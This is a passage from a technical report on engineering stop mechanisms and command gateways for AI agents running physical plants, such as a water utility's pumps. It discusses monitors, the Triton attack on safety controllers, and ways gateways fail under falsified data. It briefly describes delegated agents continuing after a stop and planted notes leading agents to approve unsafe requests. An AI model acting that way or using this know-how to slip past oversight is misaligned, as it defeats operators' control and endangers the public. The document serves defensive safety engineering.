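The tank's process safety time, from the bad order to the overflow, is 300 seconds. The table adds up the time each step takes when the monitor or an operator triggers a stop. The calculation uses the conservative assumption that water keeps arriving at the full rate until the valve is fully closed.

| Step | Duration | Time since the bad order | Tank level |
|---|---|---|---|
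| Detecting that the order is wrong | 60 s | 60 s | 3.68 m |
| Deciding to stop | 30 s | 90 s | 3.72 m |
| Transmitting the command | 5 s | 95 s | 3.73 m |
| Closing the inlet valve | 60 s | 155 s | 3.81 m |

The stop finishes with 145 seconds to spare and the water 19 cm below the overflow. A common rule of thumb sets a stricter limit of half the process safety time, to allow for sticky valves and optimistic estimates. This stop exceeds that limit by five seconds. Closing the valve faster risks a pressure surge in the pipe, so the utility would do better to save the time on detection or decision.

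If the utility required a manager's approval that took ten minutes, the total would be 60 + 600 + 5 + 60 = 725 seconds. By then the tank would have been overflowing for 425 seconds and could have lost 57 cubic metres of water. Faster equipment couldn't prevent the overflow, because the approval alone takes twice the available time. With the other steps unchanged, a person has at most 175 seconds to decide, with no margin. The utility could instead let the stop go ahead after 30 seconds unless somebody vetoes it.

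The float switch triggers a stop without any decision step. The water reaches the float, at 3.85 m, only if the first stop fails, and this takes about 188 seconds. Transmission and valve closure take another 65 seconds, so the inflow ends at 253 seconds with the level just under 3.94 m.

These calculations are correct only for the assumed flow. If the net inflow were 16 cubic metres a minute, the tank would fill in 150 seconds and even the 155-second stop would come too late. At Buncefield, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion, and nobody told the supervisors. Engineers therefore have to base the calculations on the highest flow the equipment can deliver.

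A longer process safety time doesn't help if nobody detects the fault. Buncefield's staff had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the first spill. A warning that the gauge reading wasn't changing while fuel flowed in would have exposed the problem. British regulators write that later versions of the gauging system offered such an alarm. A Joint Research Centre document describes a similar function that was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for that tank.

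A stop in computing can take an hour, 12 times as long as the tank allows, and still count as prompt. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, and within an hour had ended the runs and isolated the machines. The institute found no resulting harm.

### How likely a stop is to fail

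A stop mechanism that is fast enough on paper can still fail when it is needed. The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. If a float corrodes in place, for example, the plant runs normally until the water rises. Engineers look for such failures with proof tests, in which they lift the float or simulate high water and check that the valve closes.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and tests are yearly, so that T is 8,760 hours and λT is 0.00876. At a time t after a test, the probability that a single channel (one complete chain of sensor, logic and actuator) has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This probability grows from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is the average probability of failure on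 demand:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2 = 0.0044

That is about one failure in 230 demands, which just meets the tank's target of 0.005.

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two channels can stop the process, so the stop fails only if both are broken. If they fail independently, the probability of that at time t is (λt)², and its average is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3 = 0.000026

A two-out-of-three arrangement stops the process when at least two of its three channels signal a stop. It fails if any two channels are broken. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of failure at time t is about 3(λt)², and the average from 0 to T is (λT)², or 0.000077.

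Adding a second channel thus seems to make the stop 170 times more reliable. That result depends on independence, and similar channels in the same place often have common-cause failures. The same damp can corrode both floats, or the same technician can set both at the wrong height. Engineers represent this by a factor β, the share of failures that disable all the channels together. With β at 5 per cent, the common-cause failures behave like those of a single channel and contribute

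βλT/2 = 0.05 × 0.00438 = 0.00022

Independent failures of the two channels contribute 0.95² × 0.0000256 = 0.000023. The total probability of failure is 0.00024, and nine-tenths of it comes from the 5 per cent of failures with a shared cause. The second channel therefore makes the stop 18 times less likely to fail, compared with 170 times if all failures were independent. Adding more channels of the same kind can't bring the probability below 0.00022.

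The one-out-of-two arrangement is still the least likely of the three to miss a real danger, but either channel can stop the process by mistake. If each channel gives a false stop signal at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 11 years, two channels that can each stop the pumps produce nearly twice as many false stops as one channel would. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, a false stop occurs only if a second channel gives a false signal before the first is repaired, here within 24 hours. Nearly all the remaining false stops therefore have a common cause. The table uses the 5 per cent common-cause share for false signals too.

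| Arrangement | Probability of failing to stop, independent failures only | The same with 5% common cause | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 11 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 6 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 220 years |

This is why plants use voting. A two-out-of-three arrangement is slightly more likely than one-out-of-two to miss a real danger, but it causes far fewer false stops. Each false stop leaves the tank draining as the evening peak approaches, and operators who have been through several may start to bypass the system.

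Voting between sensors doesn't protect against the failure of a component they share. If three floats all signal one inlet valve with a failure rate (λ) of 10⁻⁶, the stop is no more reliable than a single channel. The same applies to two AI monitors that use the same language model. Nobody has established what share of their failures would have a common cause (β), but 5 per cent looks optimistic. If it were half, the pair would be only about twice as reliable as one monitor.

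The formulas also describe only random breakdowns. Design mistakes are present in every copy of a product from the start, and IEC 61508 deals with them through requirements on how engineers specify, build and check a system. An AI model's misjudgements are more like design mistakes than breakdowns of worn parts, so giving a model a failure rate (λ) and adding it to the table would be misleading.

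### Attacks on the stop mechanism

An attacker can disable every channel at once and choose the moment. The Triton malware, found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was a step towards that. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, uses another name for Triton and describes it as a tool for replacing the logic in Schneider Electric's Triconex safety instrumented system. Altering a safety system does not necessarily cause an accident, but it leaves the plant unprotected when something else goes wrong or the attacker makes something go wrong.

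OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, estimates that the attackers entered the company's office network in 2014. By mid-2017 they had reached the engineering workstation used to program the safety controllers, and that August they first tried to install their code. The controllers detected an error in the code, and their fail-safe design caused the accidental shutdown that exposed the attackers.

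The safety controllers were separate from the ordinary controllers, but an attacker could reach their workstation over the network. Triconex controllers have a physical keyswitch that must be in the "program" position before they accept new logic. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators to display an alarm whenever the switch was in that position, and to remove and secure the key. It also warned against connecting laptops from other networks to the safety network until somebody had checked and cleaned them.

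Dragos concluded that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* says that it exploited vulnerabilities in Triconex. This disagreement matters more to the manufacturer than to other plants, because Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* judged that attackers could repeat the approach on any process safety system. A utility that uses AI agents has to make sure that neither the agents nor any computer they can control can reach the workstation that programs the safety system.

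Attackers can also do harm by triggering a stop mechanism that works as designed. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examines smart electricity meters that a supplier can switch off remotely. Britain planned to install 47 million of them, according to a Light Blue Touchpaper post of the same name (2010). The energy companies wanted the switch so that they could move customers with unpaid bills to prepayment without going to court.

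Anderson and Fuloria imagined an attacker taking over the central control system, ordering every meter to cut the supply, and then changing the meters' cryptographic keys so that the power companies couldn't turn them back on. Millions of homes would lose power for days, and some for weeks. People would die from cold, failed medical equipment, or electrocution while trying to bypass their meters. A software error could do much the same. Attacks on a grid usually have to reach well-defended power stations or substations, but here the companies would have installed a switch in every home.

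### Easy stopping and safe stopping

Anyone can press the stop button on Perez's escalator, even without a good reason. Restricting access would prevent some wrongful stops, but some necessary ones would then come too late. How far to restrict it depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does and how long a necessary one can wait.

The pump-scheduling agent should be easy to stop. Blocking it at the gateway and pumping a steady 4 cubic metres a minute does little harm for an hour, so anyone on shift should be able to do it alone. Cutting the pumps' power is riskier because the tank then starts to run dry. A remote command that could cut the power at every pumping station in the region would be as dangerous as the switch in the meters.

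One protection is a switch that works only on site, so nobody can operate it from another country. The Triconex key does this for changes to the safety logic. But the utility's hilltop tank is unattended, so a local button is no use in a five-minute emergency. Buncefield had the opposite problem, because the people watching the tank couldn't directly stop two of the three pipelines. Unless the automatic switch operated, they had to telephone another terminal or activate a manual call point on the neighbouring site. For the utility's tank, it makes sense to allow a remote stop but require someone to be on site to reset the safety system or change its logic.

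Another safeguard is to require two people to approve an action. Anderson and Fuloria borrowed this rule from the control of nuclear weapons, and proposed that taking over another company's meters should need approval from several companies, or from one company and the regulator. It would be difficult to find a second person in the 30 seconds the tank allows for a decision. The rule fits better for requests to weaken the tank's protection, such as bypassing the float during maintenance.

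Limiting how many customers a command can affect in a day reduces the damage from a successful attack. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that the regulator could keep its key in equipment that normally allows only a few thousand meter takeovers a day. At 3,000 a day, an attacker would need more than three and a half years to take over the meters of a company with four million customers. But Anderson and Fuloria also proposed using takeovers to rescue customers after an attack, and a rescue at that rate would take just as long. Someone therefore has to be able to lift the limit in an emergency, which makes that person's credentials a target for attackers.

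Some stops can take effect after a delay. Anderson and Fuloria proposed about 14 days' notice before a meter moves to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before anyone lost power. To reduce demand during a shortage, they preferred raising a customer's price tenfold for two hours to cutting the customer off, which largely removes the need for a remote switch. They also discussed local overrides, but did not consider an emergency "on" switch for everyone a complete answer, because criminals could abuse it to steal electricity. In 2010 they saw no agreed solution, and designers still have to choose an approach separately for each kind of stop.

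### From proof tests to stand-down drills

The older high-level switches at Buncefield, from the early 1980s, could not be checked in place. The new switch on Tank 912 could be, but its test lever disabled it. A good proof test therefore exercises the whole path from sensor to valve and ends with a check that everything is back in working order. The λT/2 calculation assumes that each test leaves the equipment as good as new, but if a test leaves the switch disabled, the probability of failure is 1 until someone finds the fault.

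The calculated reliability also no longer holds if a plant runs without the protection. Buncefield's managers kept Tank 912 in use for nearly three months in 2004 when its high-level switch was known to be broken. Running without a switch for three months of a year adds about 0.25 to that year's average probability of failure, more than 50 times the figure for the single channel in the table.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to check whether an agent has stopped, which a proof test of the float and valve doesn't show. The organisation tells the agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The article recommends that organisations pass the drill before giving agents access to their systems, and that they run it with agents working as a team.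 Testing agents one at a time can miss what they will do as a group. In the article's example, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and files before the Hugging Face attack.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky gives more detailed steps for companies that run broadband networks. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including an update that waits in a queue and a message to a supplier. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks independently that the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, that the credentials no longer work, and that the logs recorded it all. A dashboard showing that the agent has stopped isn't enough. In Eurasia Review's hypothetical military supply system, the main screen confirms the stop while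 a delegated agent goes on redirecting shipments through another service.

At the water utility, the staff could run the drill on a copy of the control system with all three agents active. They would inject a bad pumping order, start a stopwatch, and then block the pump-scheduling agent at the gateway. The gateway log and the simulated flow meter would show whether the agent's commands had stopped and whether the safe flow had begun within 155 seconds. The staff would also need to check whether the purchasing agent was still buying electricity for the cancelled schedule, or the dosing agent was passing on requests on behalf of the blocked agent.

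A test of a stop mechanism has to measure time from the moment the bad command is issued, because timing from the press of the stop button leaves out detection. The Cybernews article *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that ends an agent's process, blocks it from restarting and cuts its network access. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a similar point about detection, telling Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

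The stand-down drill is still a proposal, and a few successful runs would prove little. If a stop works in n independent drills without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability is roughly 3/n. To support the tank's target of 0.005, the utility would need about 600 successful drills in a row, or 50 years of monthly ones. It could automate most of them in simulation and run fewer physical tests of the valve and pumps. The calculation also assumes that the agents stay the same, so the utility would have to restart the count with each new version of the model.

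## Limiting what an agent can do without stopping it

The order that could have overfilled the utility's hilltop tank was only partly wrong. The pumps deliver 12 cubic metres a minute and the town draws 4, so a smaller order would have supplied everyone and filled the tank more slowly. If a limiter between the agent and the pumps had reduced the order, nobody would have needed to stop the agent or run the pumps in its place.

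Such a component needs an operating envelope, the set of process states in which an agent may act and the commands it may give. For the pump-scheduling agent, the envelope might include pump flows from 0 to 15 cubic metres a minute, flow changes of at most 10 cubic metres a minute at a time, and tank levels between 2.0 and 3.8 m.

### Limits and instructions

The utility could write the same limits into the agent's instructions, but they would hold only while the model followed them. An envelope has to hold even when the model misreads its instructions, loses track of them or follows a malicious message instead, so a separate program enforces it.

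*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes this arrangement on a real machine that deposits thin-layer mirror coatings. An LLM agent operates the machine, but its capability is "bounded by construction rather than by instruction". The agent has no safety logic of its own. Its calls pass through the same interlocks as the operator's panel buttons, so an interlock that stops a person also stops the agent.

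An agent that is working properly can still request something outside its envelope. In the live-plant experiment described earlier, *Narrow and Deep*, the agents knew their goal but not which setpoint they could change, and had to learn that from refusals. Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint concerned the chilled water. The plant's operating knowledge includes advice to adjust the chilled water together with the air temperature, so the requests were sensible, even though the agents had no authority to make them.

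### How a command passes through the gateway

The command gateway is the natural place to enforce the envelope, because all of an agent's commands go through it. Suppose the pumps are running at 4 cubic metres a minute and the agent orders 12. The gateway works through the order in steps:

1. It authenticates the sender and checks that this agent may change this setpoint. The dosing agent can't order pumping, whatever its reason.
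2. It checks the range. An order for 12 is within the limit of 15.
3. It checks the rate of change. The flow would rise by 8, and the limit is 10.
4. It predicts the process state. With the town drawing 4 cubic metres a minute, the tank would gain 8 and the level would rise 8 cm in the next minute.
5. It passes the order, clips it to the nearest acceptable value, holds it for a person's approval, or refuses it.

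The faulty order passes the first three steps, and only the prediction step links it to an overflow. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measures the effect of such a step in a standard model of a small power grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. The 500 simulated attacks produced 421 unsafe commands, such as one to disconnect a heavily loaded line. A gateway that checked only the format and range of each command released all 421. A filter that looked for suspicious text in the agent's input released 210. A gateway that calculated the resulting power flows released none, and its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds.

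The commands in this test came from a random generator rather than a language model, and Rafy had set the generator to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time. The gateway used the same grid model that defined which actions were unsafe, so the perfect score shows that the software applies its own rule correctly, but not how often the rule would be right on a real grid.

Clipping suits a single quantity such as a flow. It can be dangerous when several commands depend on each other, for example if the gateway reduces the pump speed but opens a valve as far as the agent asked. The gateway also has to report the change to the agent, or the agent will plan for more water than is delivered. Refusing a command also carries risk, because the previous setpoint stays in force and may no longer be suitable.

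The gateway in *Narrow and Deep* also refuses a command if a person has recently changed something on the plant, which keeps the agent from overwriting an operator's correction. It limits the total change in an hour. After writing a value, it reads the value back and records the command. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a filter that simulates each change an LLM proposes for a machine that handles material in rolls, and rejects changes that make control worse even if they respect every limit.

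Designs that let the agent revise a rejected proposal and try again need a limit on retries. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a cautious fallback policy or a human operator takes over after a fixed number of attempts. *From Detection to Action* (2026) sets a time limit instead, after which the plant's safety system takes control. A time limit is better for the tank, because three slow attempts could use up the whole 300 seconds.

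### The Simplex architecture

If a gateway keeps refusing an agent's commands, the process is left without a controller. Lui Sha proposed a solution in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple fallback that engineers can verify. The complex controller runs the process as long as the fallback could still recover from the complex controller's next action. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes the aim as combining the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

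In a sorting program, for example, a fast, complicated routine sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but proven routine sorts the original list. The final result is correct even if the complicated routine is full of mistakes, so nobody has to verify that routine. This makes the approach attractive for AI agents, which nobody knows how to verify.

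*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, reports that dividing a development budget among several different versions of a program can make the system more or less reliable, depending on its architecture. The important thing is to have a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions. For the utility, a plain pump controller with a few fixed rules is a better fallback than a second AI agent.

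Nobody can undo a physical process and start again, as they can with a list, so the switch has to happen while the fallback controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose the fallback needs 65 seconds to bring the pumps down to the town's demand, the same time the utility earlier allowed for sending a command and closing the valve. With a net inflow of 8 cubic metres a minute, the water rises another 8.7 cm in that time, so the fallback can prevent an overflow only if it takes over before the water reaches 3.91 m.

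If the switching logic checks the tank once a minute, the water can rise another 8 cm between checks, so the fallback has to take over at 3.83 m. At a net inflow of 16 cubic metres a minute, it has to take over at 3.67 m, only 7 cm above the starting level, so the agent would lose control of the pumps almost every time it filled the tank. Checking every five seconds raises the switching level at that inflow to 3.81 m, which gives the agent more freedom without reducing safety.

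Engineers call this kind of supervision "runtime assurance", and its best-known use is in aviation. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that continuously predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. The F-16 system shows that runtime assurance can work in service, though an aircraft's motion near the ground is much better understood than the chemistry of a town's water.

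### Shielding and control barrier functions

Simplex switches the whole process to another controller, whereas shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, intervenes in individual actions. Engineers use a model of the process to work out which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks or replaces any other action the agent chooses. The shield can also operate during training, so that the agent learns within the limits before it runs in the plant.

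Checking an agent's actions gets harder as the number of possible states and actions grows. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) limits the actions in its grid simulations by letting the agent either do nothing or disconnect a single line. On a grid with 20 lines, that leaves 21 choices. Letting the agent disconnect two lines at once would add another 190. The short list is easier to check, but it excludes most of what a human grid operator might do.

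Control barrier functions replace the list with a formula. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the process is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, h is the distance in metres between the water and the overflow. At every step, a command has to satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.25, the water may use up at most a quarter of the remaining room each minute. The next table applies this rule to the faulty order, assuming that the pumps respond at once.

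| Minute | Room at the start | Least room the rule allows at the end | Room at the end if the order passes | Net inflow the gateway permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 0.30 m | 0.32 m | 8 m³/min |
| 2 | 0.32 m | 0.24 m | 0.24 m | 8 m³/min |
| 3 | 0.24 m | 0.18 m | 0.16 m | 6 m³/min |
| 4 | 0.18 m | 0.135 m | 0.10 m | 4.5 m³/min |
| 5 | 0.135 m | 0.101 m | 0.055 m | 3.4 m³/min |

The gateway passes the order unchanged in the first two minutes, although in the second minute the order is exactly at the limit. In the third minute, the gateway cuts the net inflow to 6 cubic metres by running the pumps at 10 instead of 12. At the end of the fifth minute, when the tank would have overflowed without the rule, the water is still 10 cm below the edge and rising more and more slowly.

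A larger γ gives the agent more freedom near the limit but makes the correction more abrupt. If γ were 1, the gateway would pass the order in full for five minutes and then have to cut the net inflow from 8 cubic metres to zero at once. If γ were 0.1, the gateway would cut the net inflow to 4 cubic metres in the first minute.

The rule as it stands would still cause an unnecessary shutdown, because the water passes the tank's safety float, at 3.85 m, during the fourth minute. The utility should measure h from a lower line, for example 3.80 m. With that line, h starts at 0.2 m and the gateway permits only 5 cubic metres a minute from the beginning. The Simplex switching levels also need a correction of 15 cm, because they were worked out for the overflow.

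A control barrier function also needs at least one available command that satisfies it. If the pumps take a minute to slow down, a command that appears to satisfy the function may come too late, so the prediction has to include that delay. Simplex can be combined with a barrier function, which adjusts ordinary commands until that is no longer enough and the fallback controller takes over.

### Language-model agents behind a gateway

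The two experiments on real equipment provide more evidence about enforcement than about safety. In *Narrow and Deep*, every setpoint change during the 14 runs went through the gateway, and every run ended with the original setpoint restored. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting changes after reaching its cumulative limit, and the gateway refused five commands in a row. But the runs involved one setpoint each and modest targets, and nobody tried to attack the gateway. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* reports that nobody has tried to break the coating machine's safety layer either. That layer protects the machine but has no model of the coating process, so it can't predict whether a permitted recipe will produce a good mirror.

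Researchers can do many more runs in simulation and let worse failures happen. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash supervised a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the model chose purity targets for the products at the top and bottom, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to reach them. In some runs, a gateway copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gateway used the last target it had accepted.

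Without the gateway, the agent did better than the conventional controller alone on one task and worse on another. When the column started far from its targets, the agent's accumulated error at the 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5 per cent of runs exceed, was about 2.8 times smaller than the controller's. When the column was already on target and the incoming liquid changed, the agent's error was about ten times larger than the controller's. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, had about twice the controller's error on this second task.

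Part of the trouble came from the instructions, which told the agent to minimise the error without making clear that the original purity targets still applied. In one test condition, the agent let its targets follow the drifting column in six of ten runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced that to none of ten. With the old instructions, the gateway cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.8. It limited the damage but didn't repair it, and none of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery returned to the required purity within the hour.

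The gateway also disrupted operation. Of 590 commands it blocked, 534 involved a purity target that lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases, it replaced the blocked target with an identical one. Under one set of operating conditions, all 50 runs ended at the first command because the gateway refused it and had no earlier target to fall back on. The utility would make the same mistake if it told the agent to fill the tank to 3.80 m and also set the upper limit there. It needs a margin between the target and the limit, and a safe default for when the system starts.

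Even so, the gateway replaced 318 proposals that departed from the required purity, so not all of its interventions were false alarms. These results come from one simulated column, and the gateway's forecasts were unusually accurate because it made them with a copy of the same simulation.

### Should a person approve every action?

With a person between the agent and the plant, the utility would not rely entirely on software limits. CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. Operators can catch errors and supply context that the AI lacks, and taking part in decisions maintains the skills they need in an emergency. The agencies also hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Their advice doesn't call for a person to approve every command, though a cautious utility might conclude that one should.

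That policy helps because nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, and an operator may know that a contractor is working inside a pipe when no sensor detects it. It also avoids the problem of verifying the model, because a bad proposal has no effect until someone accepts it.

The obvious objection to having staff approve each command is that it is slow. If each of the utility's three agents issued one command a minute, staff would receive 4,320 requests a day, and checking them at 20 seconds each would take 24 hours. A delay can also make a good command wrong. If an operator approves a pumping order ten minutes after the agent sent it, the tank may already be full, so the gateway has to repeat its checks when the operator approves the order.

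People who approve thousands of good commands also stop examining them. The utility described earlier expected that, in five years, one pumping order would overflow the tank. At one order a minute, an operator would review about 2.6 million harmless orders for each dangerous one. The logged approvals would still look like evidence of human control, and managers might remove other safeguards because of them.

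The effect on operators' skill is less clear. The agencies expect human involvement to maintain it, which is plausible when an operator works out a decision and compares it with the agent's, but clicking "approve" gives little practice in running the pumps. Regular periods of manual operation would give more practice, and the utility needs them anyway in case it has to stop the agent.

These objections are strongest against requiring approval for fast, routine commands. They are much weaker for slow actions that are hard to undo, where a person has time to think and a mistake would be serious. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide similarly recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and tells organisations to classify actions by their likely effects and reversibility. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. On the coating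 machine, a person has to authorise a new combination of materials, but not every step of a recipe.

Applied to the water utility, the distinction might look like this:

| Action | Time to decide | Can the utility undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the pump flow within the envelope | Seconds to minutes | Yes, within minutes | The gateway |
| Moving the chlorine setpoint outside its usual range | Hours | Only partly, since treated water is already in the pipes | An operator |
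| Buying a week of electricity | Hours | Only at a cost | A manager |
| Widening an agent's envelope | Days | Yes, but the plant has less protection meanwhile | Two people |
| Closing the inlet valve at full speed | Seconds | No, if the pressure surge bursts the pipe | Nobody, because the agent has no access |

The last row covers actions that are both fast and irreversible, which neither approval nor quick correction can handle. The utility should block the agent from taking them and leave them to verified automation. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. For example, an agent can easily undo a single change in pump speed, but thousands of changes cause wear that it can't undo.

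A plant can move the boundary as it gains experience. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide calls this graduated autonomy and recommends extending an agent's access in stages, with a way to reduce it again after failures. Yokogawa's operators similarly entered the AI's valve settings by hand before connecting the AI. The pump-scheduling agent might spend its first months making recommendations, then control flows between 3 and 5 cubic metres a minute, and later receive the full envelope.

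Good performance at one stage is limited evidence that an agent is ready for the next. An agent that has handled small changes through a mild winter hasn't shown that it can cope with a burst main in August. A new version of the model should go back a stage until somebody has tested it.

### When the envelope fails

All these methods depend on predictions from a model that can be wrong. When Rafy made the lines of the simulated grid 20 per cent weaker than the gateway's model assumed, the gateway accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. It accepted about 6 per cent when the measured electricity demand was off by up to 20 per cent.

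The same thing can happen at the tank. Suppose the gateway calculates with a demand of 4 cubic metres a minute, but the town is drawing only 2. The tank then gains 2 cubic metres more than predicted each minute, which raises the water by an extra d = 0.02 m. Once the barrier rule starts cutting the order, the room left follows

h(next) = (1 − γ) · h(now) − d

and it settles where h(next) equals h(now), at h = −d/γ = −0.02/0.25 = −0.08 m. The water ends up 8 cm above the line that the rule was supposed to protect. With the line at 3.80 m, it heads for 3.88 m and trips the float on the way. The utility would have to lower the line to about 3.75 m, or measure the town's demand more accurately.

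False sensor data can defeat the rule altogether. If the gauge sticks, as the one at Buncefield did, and keeps reading 3.6 m, the gateway keeps calculating h as 0.4 m. The rule then permits a net inflow of 10 cubic metres a minute indefinitely, and the faulty order passes every check until the water reaches the float. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that both Simplex and shielding assume the monitor observes the true state of the process.

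Xia tested what happens when an agent and its gateway share the same false data. Solar panels can push the voltage on a local grid too high, so the grid operator sometimes limits how much power they export. In the simulation, agents requested looser limits on a standard test network with 26 solar installations. All 1,654 requests would have brought the voltage close to its permitted maximum. When an attacker subtly falsified the data from the solar installations, a gateway with standard tests for bad data approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests.

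A gateway that also read separate customer meters near the affected installations approved 3.1 per cent of the unsafe requests. It took each measured voltage, added the rise it expected from the request and checked the sum against the limit. Where its records of the network might be wrong, it could first carry out a quarter or half of the request and compare the meter readings with its forecast. But the gateway rejected 22 per cent of the safe requests, all of them within 1 per cent of the limit. Attacks designed against it got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, even after Xia closed a loophole.

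Adding the meter readings to the data the ordinary gateway used to estimate the grid's state worked less well than using them in a separate check. When both gateways were set to reject the same share of safe requests, the ordinary one approved 32 per cent of the unsafe requests and the one with the separate check approved 8 per cent. For the tank, this suggests using a second level gauge as an independent check instead of averaging its readings with those of the first.

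Xia then used Claude models as the agents. They often compared the data with the meters unprompted, but a planted note or a wrong entry in the network records could lead them to approve unsafe requests. The gateway blocked nearly all of these requests. When the agents could call the gateway as a tool, they did so in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. Making its use compulsory protects against an agent that skips the check, but here it didn't reduce the number of violations, because the remaining ones were those the gateway itself missed.

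A series of commands can also do harm even when each one is acceptable on its own. In Rosenthal's experiment, the first steps of the drift were well within all nine limits. The gateway predicted what would happen if the column kept the proposed target for 30 minutes, and the predicted result was safe. It could not predict which targets the agent would choose next. By the time it began blocking the agent's commands, its fallback, the last accepted target, had drifted too.

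Limits on cumulative change can stop a series of small changes that are each permitted. Suppose the dosing agent raises the chlorine setpoint by 0.02 milligrams per litre every day, and the gateway permits daily changes of up to 0.05. After 30 days, the setpoint has risen by 0.6 and the gateway has not refused any of the changes. A monthly limit of 0.2 would stop the rise after ten days and bring in an operator.

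Cumulative limits also block useful work. In one task in *Narrow and Deep*, the agent had to warm a room by 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C, which was still within the target band. At the utility, chlorine breaks down faster in warm water, so the town may need a steady increase in the chlorine dose in early summer. The gateway can count the changes, but an operator deciding whether to allow more needs to know how the agent and the water behaved in earlier summers.

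## How a behavioural baseline is built

A behavioural baseline is a record of normal behaviour. An operator deciding on an early-summer rise in chlorine could use it to see how much chlorine the town needed at the same water temperature in earlier years, and how large the dosing agent's changes usually were.

An agent's behavioural baseline records what it usually does, whether or not that is safe. At Buncefield, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck so often that a baseline recorded that autumn would have included a sticking gauge as normal. Unusual behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, either. To keep a town supplied when a main bursts at three in the morning, the pumps may have to run at an hour when they are usually idle. The operating envelope defines what an agent may do, but a command within the envelope can still be very unusual for that agent at that hour.

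### Process, network and agent

A process baseline records physical relations, and the most useful of these is the mass balance. Water that enters the tank has to leave it or raise the level, so the residual

r = inflow − outflow − area × rate of change of the level

should stay close to zero. If the pumps deliver 12 cubic metres a minute, the town draws 4 and the gauge sticks, the measured level doesn't change and r jumps to 8. Chlorine has a balance too. Dosing 12 cubic metres of water a minute at 0.6 milligrams per litre uses 7.2 grams of chlorine a minute. These relations hold whether a person or an agent runs the plant.

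A network baseline records which devices exchange messages, how often and by which protocol. The dosing agent might normally read the plant's data store once an hour and then send a message to the command gateway. A direct connection from the agent's server to the dosing controller would stand out even before any command was sent.

Network monitoring misses much of what matters at a plant. The *Technical Rationale* (2025) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards for the continent's power grid, explains these limits. NERC's monitoring standard doesn't require data from serial links or from 4–20 milliamp circuits, the current loops that carry many instrument readings. Flow records, a common and cheap monitoring method, list which devices communicated with each other but leave out the contents, so a chlorine setpoint ten times too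 high looks the same as a correct one.

The agent baseline fills part of that gap. It records which tools the agent calls, how large its commands are and when it sends them, what data it reads, what goal it states, and which version of the model it runs on. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting when an LLM agent's memory has changed its behaviour, separates changes in the agent's next action into changes in the choice of tool, in the tool's arguments, and in the set and order of calls. For the dosing agent, these might be skipping the temperature reading, requesting 0.9 milligrams per litre instead of 0.6, and setting the dose before checking the flow. *DriftGuard* measures the later consequences separately, because a different action may not lead to a worse result.

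| Baseline | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Relations between levels, flows, doses and temperatures | A bad command that hasn't yet affected the water |
| Network | Devices, connections, protocols, message times | A harmful value sent over the usual connection |
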